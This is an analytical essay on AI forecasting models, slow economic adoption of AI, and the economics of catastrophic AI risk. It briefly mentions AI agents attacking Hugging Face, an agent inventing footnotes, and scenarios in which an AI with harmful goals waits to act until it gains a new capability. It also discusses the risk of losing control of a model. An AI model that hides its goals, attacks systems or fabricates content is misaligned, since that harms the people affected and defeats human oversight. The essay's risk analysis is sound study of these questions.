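Errors are a separate obstacle. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has only an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* notes that such errors make organisations less willing to use AI where the stakes are high. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an agent that made up the footnotes while copying an article into a newsletter. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the newsletter to more than 10,000 subscribers. Agents have improved since then, in February, but a company that has to pay someone to watch an agent loses much of the saving.

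The cost of an error can matter more than how often it happens. Suppose AI can do a job for $1 that a careful person does for $50, but 2% of its results contain a mistake that costs $5,000. The expected cost of using AI is then $101 a job, so the person is cheaper. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $26 and AI becomes the cheaper choice.

Liability, which determines who pays for a mistake, may slow the adoption of AI. In *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, Garcia Luna (2026) notes that businesses use AI less in legal and compliance work and suggests that professional liability may be one reason. This is a plausible interpretation of the survey, not a finding. Liability could also speed up adoption. If AI became clearly better than doctors at reading scans, a hospital might be sued for refusing to use it.

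Licensing rules, which GATE leaves out, reserve some work for professionals such as lawyers. They usually require a qualified person to take responsibility for the work, but not to do every step. If a lawyer must spend 15 minutes reviewing a document that used to take two hours to write, AI can make that lawyer up to eight times as productive. So far licensing doesn't seem to have kept AI out. Allen reports that about 33% of professional services firms and 30% of financial firms were using it at the end of 2025, well above the average for all businesses. This is only rough evidence, because professional services firms include advertising agencies and software consultants as well as law firms.

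Procurement takes time because a large organisation usually wants a budget, a security review and a signed contract before it gives a new tool access to its data. A government department that misses one annual budget may have to wait for the next. In a Gallup survey of employees who don't use AI, 16% said the main reason was that they had no access to it at work. Cost also limits how much people use AI when they do have access. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had restricted its use of AI because of running costs.

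Some businesses don't trust AI, and others see no use for it. Garcia Luna found that the most common reason businesses had no plans to adopt AI was that it didn't apply to what they do. About 20% of these businesses had safety concerns, and a similar share didn't know enough about what AI can do. Trust usually depends on a track record, which is hard to build when developers replace their models every few months.

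Workers can also refuse to use AI. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that nearly half of workers who don't use it object on ethical grounds or worry about privacy and security, and some fear that it will replace them. Hollywood's unionised screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use it.

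### The case that adoption takes decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument for a long delay. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Better methods can arrive every few months, but the spread of products depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason to think AI will make those change much faster.

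A historical example of this delay is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years.

They expect the delay to be longest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good accuracy, but an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Experiences like that make hospitals slower to accept the next tool, even if it is much better.

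Most of the evidence from businesses fits their view. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) found that 95.7% of businesses in the Census Bureau's survey reported no effect on their number of employees, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts.

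Executives' forecasts deserve some caution, because the executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Businesses' past forecasts have also been both too low and too high. In the Census Bureau's data, AI use is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. In McKinsey's data, 32% of last year's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce, but only 14% of this year's said it had.

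### The replies

Critics of the comparison with electricity point out that AI doesn't need new wiring in every building. It does need data centres, but its developers build those, not its users. Anyone with a phone or laptop can use a new model on the day of its release. The Real-Time Population Survey found that the share of American workers using generative AI rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025, three years after ChatGPT launched. The critics' point explains why people start using AI so quickly, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long their employers will take to reorganise around it.

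A better reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. Connecting a new system to a company's old software used to take programmers months, and AI can now do much of that work. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. Building software in-house can also let a company skip part of the procurement process.

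If AI could do a whole job, a company might take it on much as it would a new employee, with a login, some instructions and a manager. Companies absorb new employees in weeks without redesigning the workplace. Someone would still have to accept liability for the AI's work and, in medicine, grant it a licence.

AI use can also spread without established companies reorganising, if new companies replace them. A start-up can design its work around AI from the first day. In Willison's figures for October 2026, 23.3% of businesses with one to four employees used AI, a slightly higher share than among those with five to nineteen. This may be because very small businesses have fewer people to persuade, but some may be the competitors that force larger companies to change.

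The most important reply for timelines is that AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else. Their staff build the tools, understand how they fail and can start using a new model before customers see it. Most of the work is programming, which doesn't legally require a license, and tests catch many of the mistakes. METR's evidence that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before comes from this kind of workplace. Other industries are far behind. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology use AI daily, compared with 8% to 17% in most of the other industries it tracks.

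Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about hospitals and insurers while the AI Futures Project is right about AI companies. Slow adoption in the wider economy is weak evidence against fast progress in AI research, and a doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't show that hospitals will adopt AI quickly.

### Growth forecasts and capability forecasts

The effect of a delay on output is easy to see in a simple calculation:

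working time saved = share of work AI could help with × share of that work where people use it × time saved when they do

Suppose AI could halve the time needed for 40% of all work. If people use it for a tenth of that work, it saves 2% of working time (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5). If they use the same AI for all of that work, it saves 20%, enough to produce 25% more in the same hours.

The speed of adoption matters even more for growth rates. If every company made the change in a single year, output would grow by an extra 25% that year, slightly more than GATE's figure for 2027. If they took 20 years, the same improvement would add only about 1.1% a year, which economists could easily mistake for an ordinary period of good growth.

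Adoption affects capability mainly through money, because companies that sell less AI have less to spend on chips. If disappointing sales cut the growth of compute in the earlier base example from fourfold to threefold a year, the gap between partial and full automation would take 4.2 years to close instead of 3.7. Slow adoption could therefore delay the economic effect by a decade or more while delaying the capability by six months. The delay in capability would be longer if investors stopped paying for new chips.

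The size of the error also depends on the model. Adding a delay in adoption would make GATE's capability dates later too, because its research budget depends on economic output. The same delay wouldn't change the AI Futures Model's dates unless the forecaster also lowered the assumed growth of compute. But revenue partly measures adoption, so if customers are slow to buy, that model's revenue method will underestimate AI's capabilities and give dates that are too late.

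### What governments can see

Most official statistics measure the slow part of this process. Governments count jobs, output and the share of businesses using AI, but they have few regular figures on how AI companies use their own models. In the Census Bureau's survey, a bakery that asks a chatbot to write a menu and an AI company that has automated most of its programming would both count as users.

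The figures can even move in the wrong direction. Lichtenberg reports that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. An official watching that series would have concluded that AI's influence was fading, while METR measured faster progress at Anthropic during the same months.

Suppose AI becomes able to do most office work in 2029, but businesses take until 2037 to use it for half of what it could do. A government that waits for unemployment to rise before preparing would start years after the capability arrived. Some dangers don't depend on businesses adopting AI. A criminal can use it to plan a cyberattack, and a developer can lose control of a model it has never sold. Regular reports on how much research AI does inside AI companies would give governments earlier warning and help them decide whether to limit frontier development.

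A long delay can also be followed by a sudden change. In the example of the $50 job, no sensible company would use AI at an error rate of 2%, but nearly all would at 0.5%. If many tasks are close to the point where AI becomes worthwhile, one better model could make it worthwhile for all of them at about the same time. Companies that had already reorganised could then switch within months, and a government that expected the slow trend of earlier years to continue would have little time to respond.

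## Why the models say little about catastrophic risk

The four models also leave out the harm that AI could do. Climate economists disagree about the damage function in their models, but the compute-centric models have no such function, so AI does no damage in them at any level of capability.

### A planner with nothing to fear

GATE's planner invests in AI to maximise the discounted value of people's consumption. The planner can't lose control of an AI, suffer an attack or discover a danger that would justify stopping early. *GATE* discusses its limitations at length but doesn't list accidents, misuse or loss of control among them. The optional uncertainty setting covers only how much work AI will automate, so the worst possible surprise is that AI automates less than expected.

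This limits what we can learn from GATE about regulation. A user can cap the size of training runs, but the cap can never leave the planner better off, because the model includes no harm for it to prevent. Such a run is therefore not evidence that regulation is a bad idea, since the result follows from leaving harm out of the model.

The other three models mainly forecast dates, but readers often treat an early date as dangerous in itself, which requires a further step:

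chance of catastrophe = chance that dangerous AI arrives × chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does

Compute-centric models help estimate when dangerous AI will arrive, but not how likely it would then be to cause a catastrophe. Suppose two people agree that dangerous AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. If one thinks it would then have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks 30%, their overall figures are 0.6% and 18%. Surveys don't settle which estimate is right. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

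The same gap appears in arguments for delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to put off superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Whether that would work depends on how people used the extra years, and the project's forecasting model doesn't cover that.

### Does an early date mean more danger?

People who infer danger from an early date usually have one or more of five claims in mind. Some depend on the date, but others depend more on the speed of takeoff.

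The most common claim is that safety researchers would have less time. This is a serious problem if they mainly need years to think and test ideas. It matters less if they can learn only from models close to the dangerous ones, because they might learn less from a decade of work on older models than from a year with nearly dangerous ones. How long they have with nearly dangerous AI depends on takeoff, and a later date can come with a shorter takeoff. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson finds that if full automation stays equally difficult, making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years. A takeoff from 2028 to 2033 might become one from 2033 to 2036. Someone who looked only at the final date would think the second case was safer, even though its takeoff is two years shorter.

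Another claim is that a fast takeoff would give fewer warning signs. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive before AI was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy, not counting its work on AI research. He didn't put it higher because adding $3 trillion requires automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to manage more than 60% before it could disempower humanity. But people can get a warning without any change in economic output, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A fast takeoff would probably reduce the number of such incidents without eliminating them. Some dangers might give no warning even in a slow takeoff. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes scenarios in which an AI with harmful goals acts only after it gains a new capability, so a period without incidents would be weak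 evidence of safety.

The claim that institutions would have less time to respond has the most support, because AI does little to shorten elections, court cases or negotiations between governments. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the act's duties for developers of the most powerful models began in 2025. A one-year takeoff would be over long before a law like that took effect. Governments and the public can move much faster in an emergency. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. But they acted after they could see the threat, and that may be too late with AI.

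Fast progress can also widen the gaps between rivals. At the growth rate in the earlier base example, a company six months ahead has about 3.5 times as much effective compute as its rival. If progress is four times as fast, the same lead gives it 144 times as much. It is less clear whether a wide gap is dangerous. A company far ahead could impose its will on everyone else, but it could also stop to run more tests without losing its lead. Growiec and Prettner expect small differences between AI systems to grow until one system dominates, but they don't think a lasting balance between several powerful systems would be good for people either.

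The fifth claim is that developers would have too little time to protect their models from theft. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model, so theft would narrow the thief's gap with the developer but not necessarily close it. Delay helps only if it comes before the training run, when there is no model to steal. If a finished model has a 2% chance of being stolen each month and the developer keeps it for a year before releasing it, the chance of theft is about 22%, unless security improves in the meantime.

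### How delay can add danger

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would make AI more dangerous, partly because chips could pile up. Suppose a government bans large training runs for two years, but companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms at the rates in the base example. When the ban ends, they could train a model with 144 times the effective compute of the last one. That covers more than half the gap between partial and full automation. If ability rises evenly across the gap, AI would go from doing 20% of tasks to about 63% in one step. It would be no more capable than it would have been without the ban, but nobody would have experience with the models in between.

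The jump would probably be smaller than that, because a company with no new models to sell has less reason to buy chips. Limits on chip production and experiments would shrink it further. So this is a good argument against banning only the largest training runs, but a weaker one against slowing everything down together.

The other reason is that the lead could pass to a less careful developer. With invented numbers, suppose the leading company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its closest rival has a 20% chance. A year's pause would halve the leader's risk to 5%, but there is a 40% chance that the rival would get there first. The overall risk is then

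0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%

which is slightly worse than not pausing. If the chance of being overtaken is 20%, the risk falls to 8% and the pause is worthwhile. So the case for a pause depends on the size of the lead and on how different the developers really are, and companies have an obvious interest in describing their rivals as reckless.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also thinks a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he often favours moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. During that pause, researchers could study the real system, but someone could also steal the finished model.

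### How much risk is growth worth?

A few economists have built models in which AI can end in disaster. These models don't forecast dates, but they show how much depends on the damage. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of human extinction for each year that people run it. Leaving out a constant for population and discounting, the expected welfare from running it for T years is

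expected welfare = e<sup>−δT</sup> × u(c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>)

The first part is the chance of surviving, which depends on δ, the yearly risk of extinction. The second is the welfare of the survivors. Their consumption starts at c<sub>0</sub> and grows at rate g, and the utility function u turns that consumption into welfare. Being dead counts as zero welfare.

It is worth running the AI for another year as long as

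value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < g ÷ δ

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. The right-hand side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Because six is less than 10, people should start using the AI, and stop once they are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 times their yearly consumption.

How soon people stop running the AI depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. People then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

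The answers differ so much because a curvature of 2 puts a ceiling on welfare. If consumption, c, is 1 today, Jones's figures imply that welfare is 7 − 1/c. Life today is worth 6, and life with unlimited consumption is worth 7. Someone with these preferences wouldn't accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death for unlimited consumption. With a curvature of 1 there is no ceiling, so a large enough gain can justify almost any risk.

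If a year of life were worth 12 times yearly consumption instead of six, people in this model would never start using the AI. They also wouldn't start if the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, because the right-hand side would fall to 5. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", the same phrase Pindyck used for climate damage functions.

In a second version of the model, the risk of extinction comes all at once when people adopt the AI, and consumption would grow by 2% a year without the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

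| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Except at the lowest curvature, halving the death rate is worth far more than unlimited wealth, because a longer life isn't limited by the ceiling on welfare and directly offsets the risk of extinction. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) finds that growth from other sources, by contrast, weakens the case for taking large risks, since people who are getting richer anyway have less to gain from taking them.

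Bostrom takes the medical argument much further. He counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and assumes that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance of annihilation were above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

When safety research can reduce the risk, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. On his assumptions about lifespans, if the risk starts at 40% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about seven years. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is three and a half years, because a launch soon becomes safe enough. If the risk falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because people would die waiting for a very small reduction in risk.

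In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström regards this as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The result depends heavily on ignoring people not yet born. Growiec and Prettner, who weigh extinction mainly against faster economic growth, come close to the opposite conclusion. Their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might give up transformative AI if some risk remained. This conclusion reverses only if the utility function has no upper bound.

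### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed anyway and asks how much people should spend on making it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

How much they should spend also depends on how much the money reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If a life is worth $5 million instead, the figure falls to 8.3%. Both figures exclude future generations. Giving modest weight to a future population as large as today's raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

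Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Assuming a baseline risk of 0.1% instead of 1% is enough to produce this result, and so is assuming that the spending is a fifth as effective.

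For the United States, 8.1% of GDP is more than $2 trillion a year, roughly three times what the largest data-centre companies are investing in 2026. It is hard to see how safety researchers could use that much money. The figure is more plausible if it includes output lost by developing AI more slowly, much as Jones counts the economic activity Americans lost during the pandemic. Nobody has measured how much safety research or slower development would reduce the risk.

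### Why faster progress could call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology at that point can't switch back, and they suffer damage worth one to five times their output.

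Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance of one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The planner therefore begins with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and adds others as the estimated risk falls. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60.

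A more powerful technology can warrant slower adoption because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so waiting a few years sacrifices a smaller share of it. If the possible damage is small compared with output, a more powerful technology warrants faster adoption instead.

Private companies adopt the technology faster than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy.

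This model can't simply use GATE's forecasts, because it requires growth to stay below its discount rate of 4% a year, and GATE projected growth of 23% for 2027. It also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, they learn much less by waiting, and a small trial may be better than a long delay. The model is about adoption across the economy, so it leaves out the risk that a developer loses control of an AI before selling it.

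### Rare disasters and unlimited precaution

Weitzman's warning about fat tails applies to AI too, because nobody has observed AI far more capable than people. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) notes that little data on AI risk exists and that knowing the properties of AI systems doesn't automatically reveal the distribution of catastrophic losses. Even a perfect forecast of effective compute would therefore leave the worst outcomes uncertain.

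Past incidents can also be misleading. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insuring AI agents, finds that incidents seem to be getting rarer for a given amount of use, while the largest losses are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming that false AI-generated statements had cost it tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. Two cases can't establish a trend, but they show why the size of losses matters as well as the number of incidents.

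Suppose small AI failures cost $1 billion a year, and each year has a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 billion a year, ten times the cost of the small failures. Yet there is a 98% chance that 20 years of records would contain no such disaster. Insurers can't solve this by selling more policies if one event could cause a loss larger than all their premiums.

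The usual objection is that this reasoning can justify any precaution, because if a catastrophe counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny reduction in its probability justifies any finite sacrifice. The same reasoning can also be used against precaution. Delaying AI might prevent one catastrophe but allow another, such as a pandemic that AI could have stopped. If both losses are infinite, we can't decide whether to delay by comparing them.

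*Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, makes a related objection to arguments that rely on how many people might live in the future. Such arguments imply that people today should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of extinction, so democratic governments can't use them to guide policy. The paper shows that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. At $10 million a life, for example, lowering the chance that all 340 million Americans die by one in 10,000 is worth $340 billion. That is a large sum but still a limit, so a government using this method could reject a precaution as too expensive, provided it had a reasonable estimate of how much the precaution would reduce the risk.

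### What a damage function would need

Almost none of the estimates needed for a useful AI damage function exist. The function would depend on capability and safeguards, not on the date, and would require measuring at least five things.

| Quantity | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm at each level of capability | Incidents and near misses per hour of use, for models of known ability |
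| Size of the largest losses | Insurance claims, simulated attacks and studies of past disasters |
| How much safety work reduces the risk | The same tests before and after a developer adds new safeguards |
| How easily people can stop using a harmful system | Drills in which organisations switch their AI off |
| Extra harm from reaching the same capability sooner | Comparisons of similar models that developers released quickly and slowly |

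The last of these would connect a forecast date to danger, but it is probably the hardest to measure, because companies that release models slowly may also be more careful in other ways. Some inputs also depend on ethical choices that data can't settle, such as how much weight to give future generations and, in part, how far great wealth can make up for a risk of extinction.

Even good data on today's incidents would leave it uncertain how damage grows with effective compute. Suppose AI now causes $1 billion of damage a year. One modeller assumes damage triples with each order of magnitude of effective compute, and another assumes it rises tenfold. After half an order of magnitude, they would expect annual damage of $1.7 billion and $3.2 billion, which would be hard to tell apart if a single large incident could double the year's total. After four orders of magnitude, they would expect $81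 billion and $10 trillion.

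## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasts of capability are also hard to test, because rival models can give similar predictions for years before they diverge. But forecasters have now published enough dated predictions to check some of them. The main milestones aren't due yet, so most of the evidence comes from intermediate predictions and from how forecasters have revised their dates.

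### How the dates moved

| Revised | Forecaster | Milestone | Old median | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| By April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Runaway AI progress | 2027 | 2028 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
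| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | During 2027 |

Cotra's revision came mostly from rethinking what transformative AI would require. Cotra decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, a less demanding standard than before, and that training might not need the very long tasks behind the highest estimates in Bio Anchors. Davidson's median of 2043 was earlier than the Bio Anchors date mostly because Davidson's new equations included AI's help with research.

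*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development during 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think a later date more likely than not. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, and other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s.

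The rest of 2025 gave some support to later dates. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought AI might complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August. Instead, progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Much of the change came from revised equations, in which AI speeds up research less before it can automate all coding.

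Four months later, the forecast dates became earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, based the change on an improved version of METR's task-length measurements and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length that an Automated Coder must handle from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone makes the date about six months earlier.

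The smaller changes in August followed the new methods based on coding uplift and revenue. METR's work at Anthropic was the biggest reason for the changes in November.

Hardly any of these revisions came from a surprise about compute, the input forecasters can measure best. Several came from new equations or definitions. Others came from test results, which can't show whether better algorithms, better data or extra compute for reinforcement learning produced them. Kokotajlo's lower threshold was a personal judgement from outside the model.

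### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. If something that took six months in the scenario actually took twelve, its pace was 50%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace for the numerical predictions at about 65%. By July, with more data, their estimate was about 75%.

The averaging method affected the result as much as five months of new data did. The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%.

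Results also varied by subject:

- AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted for the leading company.
- The length of coding tasks AI could complete at 80% reliability grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the original model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph the project had published, which contained an error.
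- Total compute was mostly on schedule, but Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that nobody had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

The last result matters most for compute-centric models, though Lifland and Kokotajlo are very unsure of it because companies no longer reveal how much compute they use. If the guess is right, AI improved considerably during 2025 without larger training runs, so a forecaster who relied on the size of the largest run would have predicted too little progress.

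In AI 2027, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and lasts a year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they adjusted these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. A larger problem is that the average includes company valuations and spending on compute, which don't measure what AI can do. AI's help to researchers, which matters most for takeoff, was well behind the scenario's predictions in February. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Such a large swing in nine months probably reflects both real progress and how hard this help is to measure.

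### The acceleration that the model put below 4%

Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the three, assigned in August a less than 4% chance to the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November. A single miss doesn't refute the model, but this was the first serious test of its main purpose, which is to predict how much AI speeds up its own development.

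The December revision had lowered the project's estimate of the speed-up from AI that couldn't yet automate all coding. If METR is right, that change was in the wrong direction.

Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in both the model's settings and its structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations is that the model may have placed the Automated Coder level too far away or underestimated how much AI helps with coding just before it reaches that level.

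The inputs may also have been out of date. Halstead had warned in August that the project hadn't updated its data series since December and didn't properly account for a rumoured backlog of pretraining improvements that could make 2026 unusually fast. Halstead and Lifland had both moved their Automated Coder dates later by hand to allow for unknown errors, but the error they discovered in November called for earlier dates.

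To update their forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those histories was February 2027. This method assumes that the model's equations are right and only its settings were wrong. If the equations are wrong, the few remaining histories may match the November figure for the wrong reasons, and the dates they give for later milestones would be unreliable.

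Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can automate gave late 2027. Staff members' reports of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028.

The model's forecast may not have been wrong, because nobody observed the 1.7-fold speed-up directly. Tadepalli points to an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour uplift of only about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by 10–12%. By the same method, the sevenfold uplift that Tadepalli once found plausible would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. The survey compares new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, so 1.3 understates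 the total benefit. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher, but not by enough to support a 1.7-fold speed-up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% but considers the move towards earlier dates overdue. AI companies had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and many forecasters changed their minds only when METR confirmed it.

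### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

Like the AI Futures Project, other forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of results with forecasts by several groups, including superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
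|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% reliability at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
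| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most, but they still underestimated progress on the two tests. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

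Todd checks whether each outcome came earlier or later than each group's central guess. Todd also made five formal forecasts on a forecasting panel, each with a range. Three of the results fell within the range, and the other two forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred.

A median forecast doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. Two forecasters might share a median of 2054 while one gives a solution by 2026 a 10% chance and the other gives it 0.1%, and the first deserves much more credit. Todd gave an event of this kind a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a poor forecast but not an absurd one.

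The misses also aren't independent, because one mistaken assumption can cause several of them. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's own forecasts fell between that trend and the earlier, slower one. Anyone who expected the faster trend to end would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and task length at once.

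The comparison also depends on the period and test chosen. Company leaders have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, so their forecasts will look accurate whenever progress speeds up. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that forecasters in a separate survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025, while the best model reached 81%. Todd is probably right that most people underestimated AI in this period, but the ranking of the groups is less certain.

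### Capability, everyday work and the economy

Most of the forecasters Todd discusses correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but many of them badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. With its default settings, GATE projects 23% growth in world output for 2027, which looks likely to be too high.

Revenue falls between the two. It beat the forecasts, but $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of world output. An industry that small can double without a noticeable change in economic growth.

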